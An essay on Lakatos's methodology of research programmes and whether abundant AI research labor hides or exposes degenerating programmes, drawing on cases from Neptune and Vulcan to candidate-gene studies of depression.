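# Progressive and degenerating research programmes when research labor is abundant

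## Lakatos's account of research programmes, and what automated labor adds

A research programme, in the philosophy of Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), is a sequence of scientific theories that share central assumptions and a plan for developing them. Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, wanted to judge such sequences over the years rather than theory by theory. Scientists routinely repair their theories after failed predictions. Lakatos did not object to this, but he judged a programme by what the repairs led to. He called a programme progressive if its new theories make novel predictions, some of which observation confirms, and degenerating if they make no novel predictions or only ones that fail.

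When Lakatos wrote, every repair to a research programme took some scientist's time. AI systems now propose hypotheses, derive predictions, analyse data and write papers, and can do so in very large amounts. This automated research labor could make it harder or easier to judge whether a programme is progressive or degenerating. An endless supply of easy repairs might keep a failing programme going and hide its failure, or the faster pace of work might expose the failure sooner. Automated labor also raises the question of whether any researcher, human or AI, can rationally give up a programme's central assumptions while others are still extending it.

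### What a failed prediction shows

Repairs are always possible because a failed prediction never identifies the assumption at fault. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the classic case for this. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, observed that a physicist cannot derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. The derivation also uses other laws, descriptions of the particular situation, and theories of how the instruments work. Write H for the hypothesis under test, A₁ to Aₙ for everything else the derivation uses, and O for the predicted observation. The argument then has a form that logicians call modus tollens:

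1. If H, A₁, …, Aₙ are all true, then O occurs.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

If H is combined with ten auxiliary assumptions and all eleven statements are logically independent, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible combinations of true and false. Logic alone lets the failed prediction rule out only one of them, the case in which all eleven are true.

One of Duhem's examples was Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Many physicists thought this refuted the projectile theory. Duhem disagreed, because the prediction also rested on assumptions about the forces that water and air exert on the projectiles. He thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a projectile theory that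 agreed with Foucault's result. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

### Hard core, protective belt and the two heuristics

If logic does not determine which assumption to blame, researchers have to decide, and Lakatos thought they do so by policy. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) divided a programme's assumptions into two groups. He developed the scheme in his essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, the conference volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970).

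The hard core consists of the central assumptions that a programme's researchers agree not to give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) stresses that these laws alone imply nothing about what an astronomer will see. To get a prediction, the astronomer has to add the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved, the assumption that no other body interferes, and some theory of telescopes and of how air bends light. These additions form the protective belt, the changeable auxiliary hypotheses that connect the hard core to observation and that researchers blame when a prediction fails. A repair is any change to the belt made in response to a failed prediction.

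The protective belt includes theories of measurement as well as claims about planets. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Jean Stas later measured chlorine at 35.5. His result contradicted Prout only if the chlorine was a pure element, and chemists certified purity by running a gas through a fixed list of chemical procedures. Those procedures could not separate two kinds of chlorine that behave identically in every chemical reaction. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's circle found the faulty assumption only in the early twentieth century, while working on a quite different subject.

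Lakatos described a programme's policy as two sets of rules. The negative heuristic is the rule that researchers should blame failures on the protective belt and not on the hard core. Researchers choose to adopt this rule, and no experiment obliges them to. The positive heuristic is the programme's partly stated plan for which models to build next and how to change the belt.

Newton's work shows how much such a plan can do. He first calculated the motion of one point-like planet around a fixed, point-like sun. His third law ruled that model out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with spheres, set the spheres spinning, and let the planets attract one another. Later he worked on planets that bulge. He knew that his first models were false and roughly what would replace them,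 and no astronomical observation prompted the early steps. Lakatos rates a repair that comes from such a plan above an improvised patch, which is one of several things philosophers mean by "ad hoc".

### Neptune and Vulcan

Newtonian astronomers twice made the same kind of repair and got opposite results.

By the 1840s the planet Uranus was well away from its calculated positions. To explain this anomaly, astronomers had considered errors in the oldest observations, a collision with a comet, a resisting medium in space, and a massive unseen moon. All of these would have changed only the protective belt. Another suggestion, that gravity follows a different law at great distances from the Sun, would have changed the hard core. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and explained the anomaly by postulating an unknown planet beyond Uranus. He calculated where it had to be, and in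 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

Mercury seemed to present the same problem. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets accounted for 527 arcseconds of this motion per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The observed motion was 38 arcseconds greater, which Simon Newcomb corrected to 43 in 1882. As he had with Uranus, Le Verrier postulated unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes how he came to believe this matter was a planet. He at first preferred a ring of small bodies, because a single planet at 0.17 of the Earth's distance from the Sun would have needed about Mercury's mass and would have outshone Mercury. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault,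 wrote to him saying he had watched a dark spot cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited the doctor, believed him, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan.

Astronomers looked for it during the total eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 and saw nothing. In 1878 James Watson and Lewis Swift both reported strange objects near the eclipsed Sun, but the positions they gave did not agree, and Christian Peters argued that Watson had mismeasured two known stars. In 1905 the Lick Observatory in California sent three parties with identical cameras to Labrador, Spain and Egypt, where they met thick cloud, thin cloud and Saharan dust. The cameras did not get a clear view until 1908, on an island in the South Pacific. They recorded 300 stars, all of which astronomers could identify.

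Other proposals also failed. Asaph Hall tried changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016, which gave the wrong motion for the Moon. In Lakatos's terms, this change altered the hard core, so it was not a repair. Hugo von Seeliger suggested clouds of fine particles around the Sun, which satisfied Newcomb. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds from his general theory of relativity, without assuming any unseen matter.

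In theory, the two repairs were about equally good. Both came from the same astronomer and the same positive heuristic, and both predicted a previously unknown body. Only observation separated them. Astronomers confirmed Neptune in one night with a good star chart, but took nearly half a century to rule out Vulcan because the search relied on total eclipses, which are infrequent, last a few minutes and often happen behind clouds.

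### The conditions for progress

Lakatos stated his standard for a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each theory in the series comes from its predecessor when researchers add auxiliary clauses, or reinterpret some terms, to accommodate an anomaly. Each has at least as much content as the part of its predecessor that has survived testing. In the essay for Lakatos and Musgrave he set two conditions:

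- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory has some excess empirical content over its predecessor, meaning that it predicts some novel, hitherto unexpected fact.
- The series is empirically progressive if observation also corroborates some of this excess content, so that each new theory leads to the discovery of a new fact.

A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other series is degenerating. "Novel" here means improbable, or even impossible, given earlier knowledge, though Lakatos and his successors later gave the word other senses. For example, someone who knows that one swan is white and infers that the next will be white has not made a novel prediction.

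Lakatos relaxed the second condition for whole programmes. Every step must still add content, but corroboration only has to come "every now and then", and he called such a programme intermittently progressive. A programme can therefore progress even though each of its theories is refuted. Galle's observation, for example, corroborated the version of Newtonian astronomy with eight planets by refuting the version with seven. Lakatos expected this to be the normal condition of science. He thought every theory conflicts with some known fact from the day someone proposes it, so a refutation alone is a poor reason to drop anything.

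Vulcan met the first condition but failed the second. The Newtonian programme was therefore degenerating on Mercury by Lakatos's definition, though it still worked well for most of the solar system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein's arrived. Einstein's theory accounted for Mercury and also predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by 1.7 arcseconds, which British expeditions confirmed at the eclipse of 1919. Lakatos wrote that astronomers took eighty-five years to go from accepting Mercury's motion as an anomaly to accepting it as a refutation of Newton. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, since only fifty-six years separate Le Verrier's 1859 memoir from Einstein's result.

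The two conditions also differ in how long they take to check. Lakatos thought that logical analysis could settle the first at once, or nearly so, whereas the second might take an indefinite time. The overall verdict is a matter of degree, and it can change, because a programme that has produced nothing for decades may recover. (Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, objected that a standard with no time limit never gives anyone a reason to stop.)

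Lakatos tried to improve on two better-known accounts of science. Karl Popper held that scientists should state in advance which result would make them abandon a theory, and then abandon it if that result occurs. Thomas Kuhn replied that in ordinary research scientists take the current theory for granted and blame themselves when they fail to solve a puzzle, until a crisis changes the profession's opinion. Lakatos accepted the tenacity Kuhn described but wanted a rational standard for it. He applied that standard to a series of theories, whereas Popper had applied his to single theories.

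### Five kinds of research work

"Research labor" covers activities that more labor speeds up very unequally. The search for an explanation of Mercury's orbit involved at least five.

| Kind of work | In the case of Mercury | What sets its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing repairs | A ring of small bodies, Vulcan, clouds of particles | Ideas, knowledge of the literature |
| Deriving predictions | The supposed planet's orbit, brightness and transits | Calculation |
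| Analysing existing data | Newcomb's reworking of recorded transits | Access to records, calculation |
| Running new tests | Eclipse expeditions from 1860 to 1908 | Eclipses, instruments, weather |
| Judging results | Peters's critique of Watson's sightings | Expert attention, agreed standards |

As of late 2026, AI systems do the first three at scale wherever the work consists of text, code and data. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a typical design. One agent proposes a hypothesis based on earlier findings. A second, the director, explores it by sending queries to other agents that run code, analyse data and search the literature, and the results feed the next round. The system can run without a person, although its designers consider a scientist's choice of hypothesis a high-leverage step. Kosmos, one of the systems reviewed in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), takes a curated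 dataset and an objective, works for twelve hours and delivers a report. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes CMBAgent, which estimates cosmological parameters from supernova data with no human in the loop.

Deriving predictions is the least visible of the three. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) breaks automated research in machine learning into seven steps: generating ideas, formulating a hypothesis, designing an experiment, acquiring datasets, performing the experiments, interpreting the results and writing a report. None of these steps consists of working out what a theory implies about unexamined cases, which Lakatos's first condition requires. Systems that write and run simulations can do this, but a system could complete all seven steps on a hypothesis that fits the existing data and predicts nothing further.

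A field's testing capacity is the number of independent tests of new predictions it can carry out in a given time. In most natural sciences, that number depends on physical things. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) has a section titled "Agents Automate Everything but the Experiment". In several of the best-known biomedical projects, including Virtual Lab and Co-Scientist, AI systems produced candidates or ranked hypotheses, and people tested them in the lab.

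An early exception is Adam, a robot that between 2004 and 2009 generated hypotheses about yeast genetics, then chose and ran the experiments to test them, within a search space its makers had laid out. "Self-driving laboratories" now automate repeated experiments and measurements, though a person usually still decides whether a proposed set of experiments is feasible and worth running. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes automated laboratories and contract research firms from which an AI system can order experiments, much as a program calls a service. *Reasoning4Sciences*, by contrast, concludes that nobody has yet connected research agents smoothly to laboratory equipment at scale. Both can be right if the first applies to standard, repeatable procedures and the second to laboratory science in general.

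Research is also limited by the supply of patients and the time tests take, which have little to do with robots. Software that matches patients to clinical trials may shorten recruitment, but researchers still have to wait to see whether the treatment works. They also have to wait for the events of the next decade to test a prediction about them.

Research on AI is the main exception, because its tests are usually computations. *ScientistTwo* (2026) presents a system that looks for limitations in the best published methods, proposes ways to overcome them, changes the code, runs the tests and drafts the paper. A reviewing agent then criticises the draft, and another agent runs extra experiments in response. Testing capacity in such a field depends on computing power, and the system that proposes a repair can test it in the same run.

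AI systems also judge results, but less dependably than they produce them. They tend to rate their own research higher than human reviewers do, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that agents can often produce a result before the field has a reliable way to judge it, and that the stages of research with the most autonomous activity do not always have the soundest checks. The usual check on a new hypothesis is a judgement of novelty, which the survey ranks as the weakest kind of check. Because this judgement is about whether anyone has had the idea before, a highly original repair to a theory can pass it and still fail Lakatos's first condition, that the new theory predict a fact its predecessor did not.

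## What makes a repair to a theory ad hoc

Scientists call a repair ad hoc when it removes a failure and achieves little else. The complaint covers several different faults. Lakatos separated three:

- The repair makes no new predictions. James Clerk Maxwell at first modelled gas atoms as elastic spheres, which gave the wrong relation between a gas's viscosity and its temperature. He then replaced the spheres with centres of force. According to Carrier, in *On Novel Facts*, this change was ad hoc because it accounted for the measured relation and nothing else.
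- The repair makes new predictions, but none of them comes true. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, and found no sign of it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that bodies contract slightly as they move through the ether. FitzGerald's version had further consequences that physicists could test, and the tests refuted it.
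- The repair makes new predictions and some come true, but it does not follow from the programme's positive heuristic. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the radiation that a hot body emits at each wavelength. It agreed with the latest measurements, but Planck had no theoretical reason for it and considered it arbitrary. Popper's standards give no grounds for his discontent, since the formula was bold and testable. Lakatos thought Planck was right to be dissatisfied.

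The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out a stricter criterion from Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar, under which a repair is ad hoc if nobody has yet verified any of its new predictions, even if nobody has tried. By that wording, Le Verrier's proposal of a planet beyond Uranus was ad hoc until Galle found Neptune.

Lakatos added the requirement about the positive heuristic because confirmed predictions can be easy to get. His evidence came from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared testing in physics and psychology in 1967. A physical theory usually predicts a definite number, so more precise measurement makes the test harder to pass. Many psychological theories predict only that one group will score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ a little, and a large enough study will detect the difference, so a worthless theory has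 about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly. A researcher could therefore make a series of unconnected patches of this kind and have about half of their predictions confirmed.

(Not everyone accepts that "ad hoc" is ambiguous. *Magic of ad hoc solutions* points out that a speaker can say Lorentz proposed an ad hoc solution "and so did Tarski", which would sound odd if the phrase had several meanings. Lakatos's distinctions still work if they describe three ways of earning the same criticism.)

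### What counts as a novel prediction

Two of these faults concern new predictions, so they depend on what "new" means. Lakatos first applied the word to facts that were unknown and surprising when the theory predicted them. One of his favourite examples was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when it would return, and it came back on schedule after he died.

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes had already objected to giving such predictions special weight. Keynes argued that the probability of a theory depends on what the theory says and what the evidence is, not on which came first. Lakatos's definition also fit some historical cases badly. Under that definition, Mercury's extra motion could not count in favour of general relativity because astronomers had known about it since 1859, yet physicists regarded it as some of the best evidence for the theory.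 Copernicus's astronomy would have had no novel success until observers with telescopes saw the phases of Venus, decades after his death.

Lakatos tried to solve this by also counting old facts that a theory explains in a new way. As Carrier recounts, Zahar replied that almost every old fact would then count. A new theory changes the meaning of its terms, so nearly any explanation it gives of a familiar fact is in some sense new.

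In 1973 Zahar proposed a new definition, under which a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve. John Worrall, another of Lakatos's colleagues, expressed the idea as a rule that "one can't use the same fact twice", first to build a theory and then to support it. Lakatos accepted the change. He wrote that Mercury had played no role in Einstein's original design, so the correct value for the precession of its orbit was an unexpected by-product.

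The history complicates Zahar's verdict. Einstein told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated it from an earlier version of his theory and got 18 arcseconds per century instead of the roughly 43 they needed. He later cited this failure as one reason for abandoning that version. Mercury's motion was therefore one of the problems Einstein was trying to solve, and it helped him choose between theories. Zahar's verdict still has some support, because the final equations contain no number that Einstein chose to fit Mercury's motion.

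Worrall's later work relies on that point. He asks whether the theorist needed the fact, regardless of how the theorist used it. His standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the wave theory of light. The theory does not give the wavelength of sodium's yellow light, but a physicist can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern then supports the claim about sodium light's wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave, because a physicist could have set the wavelength in any wave theory to match. If the same wavelength then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, this supports the wave theory itself.

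Alan Musgrave proposed that a fact is novel if the best rival theory does not predict it, so judging novelty does not require knowing how the theory being tested was built.

| A fact is novel if… | Does Mercury count for general relativity? | What a judge has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory (Lakatos, at first) | No | When scientists discovered the fact |
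| the best rival does not predict it (Musgrave) | Yes | What the rival theory implies |
| the theorist did not use it to build the theory (Zahar) | Disputed | How the theorist worked |
| the theorist could have built the theory without it (Worrall) | Yes | Whether the theory has an adjustable part that only this fact could set |

Philosophers usually call Zahar's version use-novelty. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe it as roughly what most now mean by novel prediction. They add that defenders of prediction have also weakened their claim. Defenders now hold that a novel success supports a theory more than a fact the theory was made to fit, but no longer that it is the only kind of support.

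Musgrave pointed out a serious practical problem with use-novelty in 1974. If two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, the same facts may support one scientist's theory and not the other's. Carrier adds that historians often cannot reconstruct even one route. Different historians have traced Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory to the burning of diamonds, the weight that metals gain when heated, the bubbling of gases out of solids, the nature of acids, and a general theory of gases. Each account removes a different fact from the evidence for oxygen, but chemists should be able to judge that evidence without first settling the history.

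Musgrave's own definition has a different weakness. Suppose two rival theories both fail to explain some fact, and the supporters of one add the fact to their theory as an extra assumption. Worrall noted that, under Musgrave's definition, this theory now gains support merely because its supporters were quicker. To solve this, Carrier requires a repair to explain at least one further, independent fact that the rival cannot. Maxwell's centres of force fail this test, while the Neptune hypothesis passes because it both corrected the predicted orbit of Uranus and gave the position of a new planet.

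### Why fitting a known fact counts for less

We have not yet answered Keynes's question. If a theory agrees with the evidence, why should it matter whether the theorist already knew that evidence when devising the theory?

A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher suggests one answer. Two people write down the same list of results for 100 coin tosses. One watches 99 tosses, copies the results and adds a guess about the last. The other writes the whole list before the first toss, and the first 99 entries turn out to be correct. Most people would trust the second person much more about toss 100. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person probably has some reliable method, while the first person's list matches the 99 tosses only because that person copied them.

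Copying from the data is sometimes harmless, however. Deborah Mayo gives the example of someone who calculates a class's average test score from the students' scores. The claim comes entirely from the data, and the data support it as strongly as possible. A flat ban on using a fact twice is therefore too strict. The problem is a theorist having so much freedom that the theory would have fitted almost any data.

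Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that statistics can measure this freedom. Measurements contain random errors as well as the regularity a scientist is looking for. A model with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, can fit the errors too, a problem statisticians call overfitting. An overfitted model matches the existing data very closely but predicts new data badly, because the errors in the new data are different.

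The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike had worked out how large the effect is. Let L be the highest probability that a model can give to the observed data when its parameters have their best-fitting values, and let k be the number of parameters. Because the parameters have partly fitted the errors, ln L is too high by about k/2 on average. On a new set of data of the same size, the same fitted values will do worse than the ideal ones, again by about k/2. Correcting for both gives an estimate of how well the model will predict:

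estimated predictive success = ln L − k

Statisticians usually multiply this by −2 and write the Akaike information criterion as AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, so that lower values are better.

Ancient astronomy provides a good illustration. In Ptolemy's system a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. An astronomer who adds another epicycle has three more numbers to adjust: its radius, its period and the planet's starting position on it. If the old model has k parameters and likelihood L₀, and the new one has k + 3 parameters and likelihood L₁, the new model scores better only if

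ln L₁ − (k + 3) > ln L₀ − k, or ln L₁ − ln L₀ > 3.

The epicycle adds three parameters, so it improves the model's score only if it makes the observations more than e³, or about 20, times as probable. Suppose the old model has 10 parameters and a log-likelihood of −250, for a score of −250 − 10 = −260. If the epicycle raises the log-likelihood to −248, the fit improves but the score falls to −248 − 13 = −261. If it raises the log-likelihood to −244, the score rises to −257 and the epicycle is worth adding.

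Even Akaike's penalty for extra parameters can be too small. It assumes that each parameter has a definite best value, but an epicycle that the planet does not need could have any period. Suppose an astronomer has 100 observed positions and the old model already captures everything except random error. Trying every period and keeping the best will still raise the log-likelihood by more than 5 on average, so the unnecessary epicycle would usually pass Akaike's test.

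Christopher Hitchcock and Sober applied this reasoning to prediction in 2004. A theorist who has never seen a set of data cannot have overfitted it, so a successful prediction is a sign that the theory captures a real regularity. If scientists know that the theorist took care to avoid overfitting, for example by penalizing each parameter, facts the theorist already knew need not count for less than successful predictions. On this view, Keynes was right that timing does not matter in itself, but it still matters because outsiders seldom know how much the theorist adjusted the theory to fit the data.

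### How much epicycles can fit

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson showed in 1960 that an astronomer with enough epicycles can trace almost any path. Each circle works like an arrow turning at a steady rate, and the planet is at the tip of a chain of such arrows. The sum of these arrows is a Fourier series, which can approximate practically any closed path, including a square, as closely as anyone likes. An astronomer with 100 evenly spaced observations can match all of them exactly with at most 100 circles. If the astronomer chooses the periods in the standard way, the model then predicts that the 101st position will be the same as the first, wherever the planet actually goes.

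The assumption that planets move in combinations of uniform circles therefore excludes almost nothing. An astronomer makes a risky prediction only by limiting the number of circles. Ptolemy did limit them, but to do so he introduced the equant, a point away from the centre of the large circle, and made the epicycle's centre move at a steady rate as seen from there. Its speed along the circle was then no longer uniform. Lakatos and Zahar thought this repair clearly went against the programme's own positive heuristic, which required uniform circular motion. Copernicus had made the same complaint.

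Worrall's test also distinguishes Ptolemy's system from Copernicus's. Planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards for a while. Ptolemy could reproduce this by adding an epicycle and adjusting it to fit. In Copernicus's system it follows from the basic arrangement, because the Earth regularly passes the outer planets and the inner planets pass the Earth. Both astronomers knew about the backward motion, but only Ptolemy had to use the observations to build it into his theory.

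### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Modern neural networks have far more parameters than any system of epicycles, yet they often predict new data well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law behind them.

They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

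Next they trained the same network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our solar system they gave it 1% of the correct forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then had a computer search for a formula that matched the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three did not contain the distance between the planet and its sun. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned Newton's law every time.

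The comparison was somewhat uneven because the force depends on the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly, while the transformer received only positions. In the simulation, each planet was much lighter than its sun and was not pulled by the other planets, so the transformer could infer almost nothing about a planet's mass from its path. This may explain some of the transformer's errors, but it hardly explains why three of the formulas do not include distance.

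The experiment reveals a gap in use-novelty, because a network can make successful use-novel predictions without having found a general law. The researchers had not used the test orbits in training, so the network's predictions of them were novel successes by Zahar's definition. But the test orbits were the same kind of fact as the training orbits, like the next white swan after a long series of white swans. The researchers saw that the network had not found a general law only when they asked it a different kind of question, about forces. Overfitting was not the cause, because an overfitted network would have failed on the new solar systems.

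The experiment does not rule out reaching a law by fitting data. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Pablo Lemos and others trained a different type of network on orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos's group had built Newton's laws of motion into the network beforehand. In Lakatos's terms, they supplied part of the hard core and let the data determine the rest.

### When the theorist has read almost everything

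Vafa's transformer was trained only on positions, whereas a language model trained on most of the published record can reproduce Newton's law, Einstein's equations and the figure of 43 arcseconds. If such a model proposes a theory that accounts for a known fact, it is hard to tell whether the model used that fact to produce the theory. The fact was almost certainly in the training data, and researchers have no dependable way to trace which documents shaped a particular answer.

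Use-novelty is therefore the hardest of the four definitions of novelty to apply to automated research labor. The same difficulty arises in a milder form with human theorists, who may unconsciously tailor a theory to a result they know. In 1982, Michael Gardner proposed counting as novel only facts the theorist did not know. For a model trained on nearly everything published, this rule would exclude nearly every published fact.

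Musgrave's definition is unaffected, since a judge can compare what two theories imply without knowing who or what wrote them. Worrall's definition works well for a theory written as equations, because a judge can count the adjustable parameters. It is much less useful when the "theory" is a trained network, because training fits all of its parameters to the data.

One remedy is to use training cut-off dates. A model cannot have used a fact that scientists discovered after its training data end, provided that it has no web access and its developers have not added newer material in later rounds of training. Suppose researchers trained a model only on texts from before 1915 and asked it for a new theory of gravitation. The bending of starlight would be novel for the model, because astronomers first measured it in 1919, but Mercury's motion would not be, because Le Verrier's results would be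 in the training data.

Experimenters can also seal new data, keeping the measurements secret until a research group has fixed its theory and registered its predictions. They have to limit how often anyone may check a prediction against the sealed data, because a group that sees the score of each successive repair will gradually fit those data too. The orbits that Vafa and colleagues held back were in effect sealed, and the network predicted them almost perfectly. A more demanding test would seal a different kind of measurement from the one the model was trained on.

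If a fact is already public, researchers could remove every mention of it from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it still arrives at the theory. This would be expensive for a large model, and traces of a well-known result turn up in textbooks, exercises and later papers that never state it outright. A cheaper option is to ask the model for a full derivation and check whether the fact appears among the premises. This applies Worrall's test to the argument, regardless of how the model found it. But a model that has seen the fact may still favour premises that lead to it.

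Cut-off dates and sealed data both judge novelty by the date of discovery, a test that Lakatos and Zahar gave up because it denied general relativity credit for explaining a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Under those rules, an AI system that explained a long-known anomaly as well as Einstein did would get no credit for it. It could earn credit only through a derivation that left nothing to adjust or a further prediction that nobody had yet checked.

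## The argument that more labor hides degeneration

Many people who worry about automated research labor expect it to keep failing programmes going. Their argument has three premises:

1. After any failed prediction, researchers can find a repair that saves the hard core.
2. Automation lowers the cost of repairs faster than it lowers the cost of tests.
3. Fields judge a programme largely by how much it publishes and how many anomalies it has explained.

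If all three are true, a degenerating programme can explain each anomaly soon after it appears, publish steadily, and look healthy for longer than it could when every repair took a scientist months. The argument applies even if the AI systems are careful and honest and every repair is competent.

### Whether a repair is always available

Duhem's point about failed predictions supports the first premise. In the earlier example with eleven assumptions, a failed prediction leaves open 2,047 combinations, and the central hypothesis is true in 1,023 of them, so a researcher determined to keep it has many ways to do so.

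The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1960 that logic does not guarantee a useful way to save a hypothesis from a failed prediction. Dropping an assumption removes the wrong prediction, but a repair also needs a new assumption that yields the right one. The only replacements that logic guarantees are worthless, such as "if the hypothesis is true, then whatever we observed will happen". Good replacements can be very hard to find, as the long search for an explanation of Mercury's orbit showed.

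However, a repair only has to satisfy the people working in the programme, and in some fields they can be much more demanding than in others. Astronomers could check any proposal against two centuries of precise measurements. If a theory predicts only that one group of people will differ from another, and most studies are small, an acceptable repair is nearly always available. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for some sciences than for others. Psychiatric genetics is one field where it held.

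### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's liability to depression. In the 1990s researchers could not cheaply scan a whole genome, so they picked a few "candidate genes" that biological theory linked to the illness. The favourite was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that transports serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. A stretch of DNA near this gene has a short and a long version, which were relatively easy to tell apart. Early studies found an association between these versions and depression, but replication attempts gave inconsistent results.

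In Lakatos's terms, the hard core was that a handful of genes, chosen for their known biology, have sizeable effects on depression. Researchers made two main repairs to protect it. In the early 2000s Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on experience, and reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version. By July 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations. Other researchers suggested that earlier studies had examined the right genes but the wrong variants within them.

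Both repairs made new predictions, and many studies reported confirming them. A review of 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009 found that 65% had positive results. But 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with only 27% of attempts to replicate them, and the replications that found nothing tended to have larger samples. Defenders replied that large studies measured depression crudely or ignored stress.

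Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tested the whole programme in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*. They identified 18 genes that depression researchers had studied at least ten times between 1991 and 2016. They preregistered their main analyses and ran them on data from 621,214 people. Of these, 177,950 came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the rest from an international consortium.

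For sixteen of the genes, most studies had focused on a single variant. The team tested these variants against eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes. They also tested whether the effects depended on five kinds of adversity, such as childhood abuse or poverty. Their significance threshold was lenient because they corrected for the number of variants but not for the many tests they ran on each.

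One variant passed, and only for current symptoms. Each copy lowered the symptom score by 1.7%, an effect so small that a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect it reliably. None of the interactions with adversity passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, was associated with depression in the consortium's data but not in UK Biobank.

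The team also tested the defence that large studies measure things badly. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by 66% in the same data, so the measures were good enough to detect a real effect. Even when the team ran simulations that set half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records by coin toss, a sample of this size would almost certainly have detected effects big enough for a study of 1,000 people to find. Border and colleagues concluded that the earlier positive findings were false and that researchers should abandon the hypotheses. Border called the search for a single gene or handful of genes behind depression "doomed to fail" in CU Boulder's announcement, *Do depression genes exist* (2019).

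Genome-wide association studies replaced candidate-gene studies. They test common variants across the whole genome, without any theory about which ones matter. Researchers treat this as about a million independent tests, so they divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by a million and require a result that chance would produce only 5 times in 100 million. Very few small studies could meet that threshold. A 2018 depression study compared 135,458 people who had been depressed with 344,901 who had not. The strongest variant it found changed the odds of depression by only 4.4%. Even at the usual threshold, a study would need about 34,100 people to detect that effect reliably, while the median sample in the review of 103 studies was 345.

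Border and colleagues also tested the new approach by checking its 16 strongest results in UK Biobank. Three passed, within the range of two to seven that the team had expected because the effects are so small.

The candidate-gene programme lasted about 25 years without help from AI. Border and colleagues call the original genes defensible choices given what psychiatrists knew then. But repairs to the programme were easy to make, because any team with a few hundred participants could test a new combination of gene, variant and type of stress. An AI system with the same small datasets could test all the combinations and write up those that gave positive results.

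### Whether tests get cheaper too

Denario illustrates how little effort this kind of work now takes. Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Denario project* as a research assistant made up of several AI agents. Given a dataset and a description, it can generate an idea, check the literature, write and run the analysis, and draft a paper. They have used it to write papers in fields from planetary science to neuroscience. They expect such systems to explore many possibilities "at a more superficial level" while researchers look more deeply into the promising ones. Denario usually works with data that someone else has already collected.

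But the candidate-gene story also provides an objection to the second premise. The decisive test by Border and colleagues was an analysis of data that others had collected, and AI systems do that kind of work easily. If the data for a good test already exist, automation should make the test about as easy as the repair. The same is true in fields where a test is just a computation.

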